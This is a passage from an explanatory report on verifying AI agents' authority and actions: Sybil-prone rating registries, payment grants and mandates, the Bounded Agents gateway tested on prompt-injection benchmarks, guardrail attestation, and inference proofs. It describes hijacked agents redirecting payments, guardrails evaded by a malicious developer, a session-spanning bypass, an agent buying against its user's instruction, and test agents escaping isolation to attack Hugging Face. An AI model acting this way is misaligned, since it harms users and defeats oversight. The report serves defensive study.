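2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and reserve one tag for an overall rating.
3. Use a median, or an average that ignores extreme values, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
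4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least count ratings with and without such evidence separately.
5. Make influence expensive, either through a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, or by giving more weight to ratings with larger payments behind them.
6. Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, cap the influence of each group, and extend the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group.

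They leave building and testing these repairs to future work. A fixed scale and a median would be easy to add and would stop an attacker from distorting a score with a single huge number. But a median fails once false ratings outnumber honest ones. The average rated agent on Base has about four ratings, so five false ones would be enough, and together they would cost little more than a cent. Requiring verified payments would be a bigger obstacle, though an operator that pays its own agent gets most of the money back. Grouping ratings by source of funds would penalise customers who use the same exchange, and attackers would learn to use several exchanges.

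The worst faults in the study come from the design of this rating system, in which scores have no fixed scale, anonymous reviewers can rate without buying anything, and the fee is too small to matter. A marketplace that handles the payments itself can avoid these faults by accepting ratings only from verified buyers on a fixed scale. Other problems would remain even after all six repairs. Accomplices could still praise each other, an owner could still replace the software of an agent with a good reputation, and a record of tiny payments would still be a poor guide to a $40,000 one. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on open, anonymous ratings, but it provides almost no evidence about a bank's own records of the agents it has dealt with.

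### Counts since May 2026

Later measurements show the same concentration. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to 1 September 2026, counted 530,266 registrations and 505,567 ratings on 16 blockchains. Only 21,872 addresses had written the ratings, and a single address had written every rating on Gnosis, a smaller blockchain. On BSC, registrations had more than tripled since the count in May, but ratings had risen by fewer than 200.

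In early December 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a page that tracks blockchain activity, listed 912,753 ratings in total. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one reviewer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity. None of these sources repeats the analysis of who funded the reviewers, so they support the finding that a few addresses write most of the ratings, but not the exact shares of Sybils.

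The validation registry made less progress. According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), it was running only on test networks in late April, while a working group decided how hardware attestation would work. When the blockchain 0G adopted the standard in June, 0G Labs (2026) announced only identity and reputation registries, and in September Shen and colleagues still found activity only in those two. Seven months after the launch, anyone could publish an opinion of an agent for a few cents, but there was no sign that anyone had used the standard outside a test network to record an independent check of an agent's work.

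## How can a service check that an action was authorised?

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and buys it anyway. When the customer disputes the charge, the retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The retailer can't tell, for example, whether the customer later told the agent to go ahead.

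The retailer accepted the order because the agent had a valid *access token*, a piece of data that works like a key card. Many websites issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. The customer logs in and agrees to a list of permissions, and the website gives the agent a token so that it never needs the password. The agent can still use the token at checkout weeks later, and the retailer can't see the instruction not to buy because it stays inside the agent provider's system.

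Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that such systems determine whether an app may act for a user when they issue the token. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe the permission in much more detail, but even a detailed permission from three weeks ago can't include an instruction the customer gave this morning.

### A grant for one payment

For the $40,000 payment, the bank could insist on a grant that covers this payment and no other:

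1. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields: the supplier's account number, the amount, the hash of invoice 118, an expiry time and the agent's own public key.
2. The finance manager reads the form on a screen that the agent can't alter. If the manager approves it, the manager's device signs it with a key that the agent doesn't hold. The signed form is the grant.
3. The agent sends the grant to the bank with a payment request, which it signs with its own key.
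4. The bank's software compares the request with the grant and refuses the payment if any check fails.
5. If every check passes, the bank marks the grant as used, sends the money and returns a receipt.

| Check | A request that it stops |
|---|---|
| Signature | Someone raised the amount after the manager signed |
| Signer's authority | A warehouse employee signed, who may not approve payments |
| Agent's key | A different agent copied the grant and is trying to use it |
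| Amount and recipient | The agent asks for $45,000 or names another account |
| Expiry | The grant ran out on Friday and the request arrives on Monday |
| Revocation | The manager cancelled the grant after finding a mistake in the invoice |
| Earlier use | The agent sends the same request twice |

The bank can't tell from the grant alone whether it has been cancelled or already used. If the bank's list of cancelled grants is an hour old, it may accept one that the manager cancelled ten minutes ago, so a short expiry time is a useful second defence. To prevent reuse, the software has to check the grant and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise two identical requests that arrive together could both pass, and the supplier would be paid twice, for a total of $80,000.

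An attacker who hijacks the agent after the manager has signed can delay the payment or prevent it, but can't send the money elsewhere.

Luitel proposes a similar method for the shirt order. The customer approves a structured version of the task: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The agent provider signs this version and a random task number. Every company involved stores the number so that investigators can later match the companies' records. The retailer checks the signed limits at checkout and refuses the order. The number should expire quickly, because even a random number lets companies trace a customer across their services.

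This works only if the retailer requires the signed limits. If it also accepts orders with only a valid token, the agent can omit the limits and buy the shirt as before. The safer rule is to refuse an agent's purchase unless somebody has explicitly permitted it.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

To apply that rule, a service has to know it is dealing with an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends three checks on every consequential request. The service first checks the operator's signature to find out who sent the request. It then checks whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible. If the request passes, the service acts and sends the person a receipt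 so they can challenge what the agent did.

The first two checks depend on the agent's cooperation. Some agents work inside the customer's own browser or phone, and the service then sees the same cookies, account and device as usual. Bot-detection software may sometimes flag clicks as probably automated, but it can't establish whether the customer allowed them. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

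The service can still rely on its own limits, which apply to people and agents alike. Asking a person to confirm an action helps only if the request reaches them by a route the agent doesn't control, since an agent in the customer's browser could click "yes" itself. For the $40,000 payment, the bank could send the confirmation request to the finance manager's phone.

### Google's payment mandates

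Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives merchants and payment companies a common format for grants, which it calls *mandates*. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

If the customer is present, the merchant first signs the final basket, including the price. The customer then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate, and approves both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed basket, so nobody can later change the price or the goods without detection.

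A customer who will be away during the purchase first approves *open* mandates, which set limits such as one shirt for up to $30 by Friday and include the agent's public key. When the agent has found a shirt, it signs *closed* mandates for that particular basket. The merchant checks the basket against the limits, and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against them before releasing the means to pay. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, even when they refuse.

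In Luitel's example the customer never approved a mandate to buy anything, so a merchant that followed the specification would have refused the order.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires all checks to run in ordinary, predictable code, even if a language model handles the conversation. But one of its rules depends on the agent's compliance. To keep an agent from buying several shirts with one open mandate, the specification forbids it to present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the last one. A misbehaving agent could ignore this rule and go to two merchants, neither of which would see the other's sale. The credential provider could more easily notice, so it should keep its own record of the mandates it has honoured.

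The specification also lets companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the customer's signature. This is weaker evidence in a dispute like the one over the shirt, because the provider may be at fault.

AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the customer wants, how long companies must keep mandates, how they resolve disputes, or how one shopping agent can delegate to another. Its documentation lists real-time bank transfers on the roadmap, so the manufacturer's bank might not be able to use AP2 yet.

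### Mastercard's version

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification at version 0.1, uses the same underlying format as AP2. This format, SD-JWT, lets the holder of a signed statement reveal some fields and hide others, so a merchant needn't see everything the customer approved. According to a summary on the Legal Context Protocol's website, Google helped develop the scheme, which has three layers. In the first, an issuer signs a credential, valid for about a year, that links the customer to a means of payment such as a card. In the second, the customer signs the limits for the agent. Together, the three layers form a chain of evidence that the agent acted within those limits.

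AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap more than they compete. AP2 assigns duties to each party in a sale, while Verifiable Intent concentrates on the credentials. For a relying party, the main difference is that Verifiable Intent's chain starts with an issuer that has already connected the customer to the card, which is a stronger basis for trust than a list of trusted agent providers. Both schemes still depend on the agent's limits being written well.

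### When every check passes and the payment is still wrong

Suppose the finance manager tells the agent to pay the supplier what the firm owes. The agent reads a forged invoice and enters the forger's account number, and the manager signs without comparing it with the supplier's real one. The request passes all seven of the bank's checks because it matches the grant exactly. Luitel recommends keeping the principal's original words alongside the approved limits. Investigators could then see that the agent introduced the wrong account, but only after the money was gone.

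Some instructions don't translate into limits. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. A cap of $400 a night would have prevented that, but the word "good" can't be expressed as a limit.

An action can also do harm even when it stays within limits that everyone understood. If the manager signs a standing grant for supplier payments of up to $50,000, the agent can pay for the same delivery twice. A grant for a single invoice prevents this, but the agent then has to ask the manager every time.

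Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an agent may update suppliers' details and pay suppliers on the firm's list. An attacker who hijacks it can replace a supplier's account number with their own and then make a payment to that account. Software that examines one request at a time will allow both steps. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email, and so can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

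### The Bounded Agents experiments

Muruaga built a system to stop such combinations. Every action passes through a gateway between the agent and its tools, which keeps a history that the agent can't edit. The gateway allows an action only if it passes six checks:

1. *Identity*: the request comes from a known participant in the task.
2. *Scope*: the agent may take this type of action on this resource, the action doesn't complete a prohibited combination, and it stays within budgets such as a maximum number of irreversible actions.
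3. *Context*: the request belongs to this task, so nobody can replay it from another one.
4. *Approval*: a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly these details.
5. *Evidence*: the gateway can write to its log. If the log is unavailable, nothing happens.
6. *Intent*: the action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

For the fourth check, the gateway calculates an impact score. It rates the action from 0 to 1 on irreversibility, reach and the sensitivity of the data, and adds up the ratings with weights that the organisation chooses. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a $40,000 payment rated 1, 0.6 and 0.3 scores

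0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74

A $20 postage payment rated 1, 0.05 and 0.1 scores about 0.54. If the threshold is 0.6, only the large payment needs a person's approval.

When an agent passes work to a second agent, the second gets only the permissions that the first agent has and its own role allows, and it inherits every prohibition. Its budgets can't be larger than the first agent's, and whatever the first agent has used counts against them. From these rules, Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can damage never grows as work passes down the chain.

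A second proof shows that the gateway prevents harmful combinations of actions if it handles requests one at a time and its prohibited list is complete, meaning that every harmful outcome requires at least one pair of action types on the list. One action in the pair must come second, and the gateway refuses it because the first is already in the history.

Muruaga tested the system on three public collections of simulated attacks.

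| Collection | Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
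| AgentDojo | Manipulation of records and bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The first two collections involved no live agent. Muruaga only checked whether the gateway would let the attacker's action through, so every attack succeeds without the gateway. In AgentDojo, a live agent worked on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the agent had given in completely. There were 609 combinations of a task and an attack.

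Most direct-harm attacks got through because a single permitted action did the damage, so there was no combination to prohibit. When Muruaga removed one pair from the prohibited list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The stealthy attacks that succeeded used two data-exporting tools that were labelled as tools that write data. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, which was possible because the list didn't prohibit reading and then deleting.

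The gateway's main weakness for payments is that its rules mostly concern types of action, and paying a supplier is the same type of action as paying a thief. The gateway can distinguish the two if a grant names the account, and its fourth check requires such an approval when the impact score is high enough. A bank could therefore use exact grants for large payments and prohibited combinations for the many small ones that nobody approves individually.

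Agents completed fewer of their users' tasks with the gateway in place. By a weighted average of Muruaga's results, the completion rate was about 84% without the gateway, about 76% with it when a simulated person granted the approvals needed, and about 70% when the gateway refused everything that needed approval. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with simulated approval. The gateway added negligible delay, since 99% of checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond on an otherwise idle laptop.

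Progent, an existing system that also enforces rules outside the model, did about as well in Muruaga's comparison. With handwritten rules, it stopped every attack in the domains available for the test, and its agents completed 59.7% of the banking tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence for enforcing rules outside the model than for this set of six checks.

Muruaga also tested the gateway with attacks designed to simulate someone who knew exactly how it worked. The gateway blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a prohibited outcome. The other succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in the next, because the history resets with each session. This is a serious gap for an agent that works every day, since a hijacked purchasing agent could change a supplier's account number on Monday and send a payment to it on Tuesday.

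Muruaga says the system's guarantees don't cover attacks that span sessions, harmful details in a permitted action, or misuse of a single permitted action. The tests were also easier than real use in some respects. All the tasks were artificial, Muruaga set up the rules separately for each collection, and the inserted attacks didn't adapt to refusals.

### The AI AGENT Act and NIST's concept paper

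US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would require large online platforms to let users delegate their access to agents. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, and their agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and keep real-time records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for limited, revocable permissions and for auditable records of what agents do.

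The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) is more detailed, though the bill as introduced may differ. It covers consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so the manufacturer's payment would probably fall outside it. An agent with a certificate from a recognised body would count as compliant unless someone proved otherwise. The body could not get most of its revenue from any single agent provider or platform. That would keep it from depending on one client, but a body funded by fees from many providers would still have the conflict of interest that Moody's had.

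The bill also leaves the dispute over the shirt largely unresolved. The customer could obtain the provider's records, but Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence connecting the records of all three companies. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't allocate the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation, and doesn't deal with agents that operate the user's own browser.

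Warner cited an attack earlier that month in which agents OpenAI was testing escaped isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Registration and grants would do little against agents that get in through security flaws, because those agents never request permission.

The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. There is no sign that the committee has acted on it since. S. 5051 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) covers a different Warner bill, on AI risk management and security, which Senator Ted Cruz blocked in September.

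NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), had already raised the questions of how an agent can show what it is authorised to do and on whose behalf, and how to keep records of its actions that others can check. According to Luitel, the proposed first project covers only agents that work inside an organisation, which can see and control them more easily. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, though NIST may turn to public-facing agents later. The shirt-buying agent is therefore outside the first project, and the purchasing agent may be too, since it reaches the bank from another company's servers.

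*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes the work as a potential project whose scope depends on this feedback. Until there are common rules, the bank and the manufacturer must agree by contract whose signature counts, how long each side keeps its records, and who pays when a valid grant leads to a bad payment.

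## What do hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs show?

Even a perfect grant for the $40,000 payment doesn't show the bank which software requested it. The software company may have promised that its purchasing agent compares every invoice with a purchase order before paying. If the company quietly removed that step, the grant and the request would look the same. Special hardware can report which program ran, and a cryptographic proof can establish that a computation was correct or that an action meets a rule.

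### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, and Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describe variants of the same procedure. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

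1. The software company loads the agent's program into the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called the *measurement*.
2. The bank sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The program reads the invoice, produces a payment request and computes a hash of the two together.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, this hash and the nonce.
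5. A verifier checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement has the expected value, that the hash matches the invoice and the request, and that the nonce is the bank's.

If the company removes even one line of the program, the measurement changes and the check fails. The nonce prevents the company from reusing a statement it obtained before the change.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has published an architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS, that assigns these tasks to separate roles.

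| Role | Task | In the $40,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The protected area that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip maker or cloud provider |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurement | The assessor who tested the agent |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | A checking service, or the bank itself |
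| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The bank |

### What the bank still has to trust

Anyone who obtains the chip maker's signing keys can sign statements about programs that never ran, and a flaw in the chip's firmware may let an attacker do the same. In some designs the bank also has to trust the cloud provider. For example, Jin and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's software measures the program and protects the keys. Researchers have repeatedly broken protected hardware through methods such as observing its timing or power use, and manufacturers have fixed only some of the weaknesses. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its H100 chips' protection, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

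The expected measurement is at least as important as the hardware, because a match is worthless unless someone competent has examined the program it identifies. Bicakci, who designed an attested system for scoring research funding applications with a language model, warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the system also keeps the list of approved versions. An independent body could keep the list instead. Bicakci also wants the list in a public log, so that the agency can't change its policy retroactively.

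The measured program can also have bugs. If it lets an unmeasured component run commands inside the protected area, that component may be able to bypass the checks even though the measurement is still correct.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues applied attestation to *guardrails*, programs that screen an agent's inputs, tool calls or responses and block those that seem unsafe. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it, and users can't check by inspecting the agent because developers want to keep their agents private.

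The solution is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. Everything the agent reads or writes passes through the wrapper. A user can compute the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code and compare it with the attested one, without seeing the agent.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which they also deployed as a chatbot on Telegram. They ran a small server inside the protected area as the agent's only route to its language model, GPT-5.1, so the agent couldn't avoid the guardrail. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should. This confirms that the implementation works, but signatures and hashes are designed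 to catch these attacks.

The paper puts the average slowdown at 34%. That matches the two measurements with a content-safety guardrail, but all four measurements range from 25% to 38% and average 30%. In one of them, generating a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented computer cost 18.5 times as much because the whole guardrail and its operating system had to fit in protected memory. The price rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, or roughly $140 a month for continuous use, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company that handles $40,000 payments.

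The content-safety guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples and passed 89% of the safe ones. If 10 of every 100 responses are unsafe, it lets through about 4.6 unsafe responses and 80 safe ones. A valid proof therefore roughly halves the risk that a response is unsafe, from 10% to 5.4%, but does not show that the response is safe.

Those figures apply only when the developer isn't trying to defeat the guardrail. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can experiment on a private copy until it finds harmful responses that pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users in this way and still presents valid proofs. Bicakci's system keeps the scoring criteria secret for this reason, and publishes only their hash. This prevents applicants from practising against the criteria, but it also means they have to rely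 on an auditor's opinion of the criteria.

The proof had two other gaps. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran on outside services, so the attestation covered only the code that called them. In the Telegram version, the attestation covered the answer but not the question, so a developer could pass off an old answer as the answer to a different question.

A proof that a check ran is only as useful as the check is reliable. Comparing an invoice number with a purchase order is far more reliable than recognising unsafe text, so the bank would learn more from an attestation of that comparison than the Telegram users learned from an attestation of the text check.

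### Which changes make a new agent?

In this design, the developer can replace the private agent without changing the measurement, which is a problem for a bank that relies on a test of one configuration. *Configuration binding* ties an agent's credential to a hash of its parts, so the credential becomes invalid when a part changes. Hu and colleagues proposed it as a defence against swapped models, but did not settle which changes should invalidate the credential.

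*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. The model and tools determine the possible actions, so any change to them should require new approval. Conversations and memories influence only the choice, and they change too often to approve each time. Zhou's certificate therefore names the model and contains a hash of the list of tools. If a programming agent adds a web browser from a plug-in store, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses its access.

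| Change | Does it void Zhou's certificate? | Possible effect on payments |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes | The agent misreads a supplier's invoice format |
| New tool | Yes | The agent can now edit suppliers' details |
| New code in an open-source tool | Yes | The payment tool rounds amounts differently |
| New code in a closed-source tool with the same public description | No | The same |
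| New standing instructions | No, as the certificate has no field for them | The agent pays without looking for a purchase order |
| New memory or conversation | No | The agent remembers a forged account number |

The gap for instructions seems serious because they can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new tool can. Otsuka and colleagues count the instructions as part of an agent's identity, and Bicakci's list of approved versions includes a hash of them. But correcting a spelling mistake changes a hash just as much as deleting a safety rule does. A separate hash for each part would let the bank see what had changed and require a new test only where the change matters. Memory probably has to stay outside the binding, but a grant that names the account protects the bank against the forged number.

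Copies of the same agent also have the same hash, so a matching hash doesn't show which copy is running. To tell them apart, Otsuka and colleagues describe a separate, short-lived credential for each running copy.

A model that runs on another company's computers is harder to check than the tools. Zhou suggests repeating recorded requests and comparing the answers. The calculation behind the 3/n limit can also be done at 99% confidence. If the answers to 50 randomly chosen requests all match, the model would differ on at most about 9% of all requests. With 200 matches, the limit falls to 2.3%.

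The method works only if a model gives nearly the same answer twice. In Zhou's tests of nine models, the similarity between repeated answers ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.114, so Kimi's repeated answers were only slightly more alike than answers from competing models.

Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent undermines the checks on every agent after it. If one agent reads an account number from an invoice and passes it to another, checking the second agent shows only that it handled the number properly.

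### A proof that a payment follows the rules

Attestation identifies the program, and the bank has to infer from this that the action was acceptable. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a short proof to the action itself. The bank and the manufacturer agree on a policy, written as a precise logical condition, and software translates it into an equation. The agent, or a program that works for it, proves that the equation holds for this action. The bank can check the proof without knowing how the agent works, and it refuses the payment if the check fails.

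In Gabbay's translation, a true statement has the value 0 and a false one has a positive value:

- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A limit such as "x is at most 50,000" becomes 0 if x is within the limit and 1 if it isn't.

The squares prevent a negative value from cancelling a positive one in a sum.

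Suppose the policy is that the amount is at most $50,000 and the recipient is on the approved list, and that the list contains accounts 12, 25 and 31. "On the list" means that the recipient r equals 12 or 25 or 31, so the whole policy becomes

L + (r − 12)² × (r − 25)² × (r − 31)² = 0

where L is 0 for an amount of up to $50,000 and 1 for a larger one.

| Request | Amount | Recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
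| $40,000 to account 25 | 0 | 13² × 0² × 6² = 0 | 0, so the policy holds |
| $60,000 to account 25 | 1 | 0 | 1, so it fails |
| $40,000 to account 26 | 0 | 14² × 1² × 5² = 4,900 | 4,900, so it fails |

The bank could do this sum itself, because it sees the amount and the recipient. A proof becomes useful when the calculation is long or some of the data is private. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the manufacturer could convince the bank that the recipient is on its supplier list without revealing the other suppliers. The bank would still need a hash of the list that the manufacturer had signed in advance. Otherwise a hijacked agent could make its own list that includes a thief's account and produce a valid proof.

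Such proofs can be short because of a property of polynomials, which are expressions built from additions and multiplications like the one above. Two different polynomials can agree at no more than d points, where d is the highest power of the variable in either. The prover writes the whole computation as polynomials, and the verifier tests them at a point chosen at random from an enormous range. If the prover has cheated anywhere, the values almost certainly differ at that point.

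Gabbay acknowledges that such a certificate doesn't show that the policy was sensible or that the translation software had no bugs. The paper gives no figures for how long its proofs would take.

### Rules that resist formalisation

Limits on amounts, times, recipients and totals are easy to write as equations. A rule about the outside world, such as "pay only for goods that have arrived", works only if somebody trustworthy supplies the fact. The equation can require a delivery note signed by the warehouse, but a signed note will satisfy it even if the boxes are empty.

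Words such as "reasonable" and "fair" are as hard to translate into measurable limits as the "good" in "a good hotel". An organisation can instead have a language model rate each purchase from 0 to 1, require a rating of at least 0.8, and prove that the model gave that rating. This doesn't prove that the purchase was reasonable, because the model can misjudge it, as the attested guardrail did when it approved nearly half of the unsafe examples.

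Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs may be unable to show anything about an agent's intentions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent following an attacker's instructions can run inside intact protected hardware and produce a valid proof that it was authorised.

### What it costs to prove a model's output

A proof can also establish that a particular model produced a particular output. This would expose a provider that charged for a large model but secretly ran a smaller one. Until recently, proofs required too much computation to be practical for any but small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens (word fragments) on ordinary processors takes about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and 526 seconds for a larger version. zkGPT, a 2025 system, takes about 22 seconds for GPT-2. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs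 impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

By November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters on a single graphics processor (GPU). Anthropic had also released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion. Solberg reports these figures for the two systems:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
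| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Text per proof | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |
| Size of proof | 135 MB | 19 MB |
| Hides the model's parameters | No | Yes |

FlashProve is faster partly because its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, its proof covers only the next token after the text, whereas Sable's covers a whole reply.

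Proving an output with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If the purchasing agent called its model 20 times before the $40,000 payment, with 4,096 tokens each time, the proofs would cost about $1.30 and take half an hour on one GPU. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast commercial setup needs to process the same text.

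These proofs also don't apply to models as providers normally run them. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with how busy the computer is. Solberg and Anthropic therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version chooses the same next token as the original 86% of the time. On two newer models, its scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic stay within 1.7 percentage points of the original's. A provider that wants to offer these proofs has to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

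Song's alternative leaves the normal model in place and proves only randomly chosen parts of the computation. If half of the work is wrong, each sample has an even chance of hitting a bad part, so 20 samples would all miss about one time in a million. But under Song's default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof 6.6 times as much work. The prototype also needed 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

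*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is much faster than proving a complete run of a model, but each check examines only a small part of the computation. The provider commits to all of the model's intermediate values, which takes 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. In the same comparison, an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a complete run of Llama-2-7B.

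Even a complete proof covers only the model's own calculation. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing systems leave out the tools that a provider runs for an agent, so a dishonest provider could invent a search result and then prove that the model responded to it correctly.

### What model services offer today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that, as of September 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services gave customers an attestation of which model had answered a request, a cryptographic proof of the answer, or a certificate linking the answer to the model and the input. Google and Amazon rent out protected computers, but their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't offer customers that protection. Anthropic published a design for protected inference in June 2025 and described it as an early sketch.

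Ansari estimated that proofs of inference were roughly five to ten years from deployment because they required orders of magnitude too much computation. The November results suggest that this was too pessimistic about the computation required, although they were released as research software rather than as part of a commercial service. Attestation needs less new technology, and Ansari expected it within two to three years if regulators required it. Song adds that attestation ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't cover those designed by Google and Amazon.

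Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. The signature lets the provider recognise its own model's text when a customer sends it back, but doesn't let a bank check which model wrote the text. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that goes further by running a language model in protected hardware, under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the instructions.

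A software company can also give the bank an attestation now by running an openly available model on rented protected hardware. If its agent depends on one of the four providers in Ansari's study, the company can usually offer at most a log of the agent's requests and the model's answers. According to noze, Amazon Bedrock doesn't keep even that log unless the customer turns it on.

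## Can a log establish what an agent did?

Suppose the $40,000 went to a thief, and the software company gives investigators its log of the purchasing agent's actions that day. According to the log, the agent compared the invoice with a purchase order, found a match and sent the request. The entries form a hash chain, and every signature is valid. This is good evidence of the log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. It is not evidence of *completeness*, meaning that the log contains every relevant action. If the agent also changed the supplier's account number that morning and the software didn't record it, the chain and signatures would still be valid. An unaltered entry can also be false, because the software may have recorded a match without checking for one.

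### Before and after a break-in

Someone who controls a whole log can rebuild its hash chain unless an outsider has kept a recent hash. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, tackled this problem for machines that are rarely online, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer only now and then. Their log uses a secret key that changes after every entry:

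1. The machine and a trusted computer share a secret starting key.
2. The machine writes an entry, links it to the previous one with a hash, and uses the current key to compute a code that authenticates the log so far.
3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one.
4. When the machine next connects, the trusted computer works out every key from the starting key and checks every entry.

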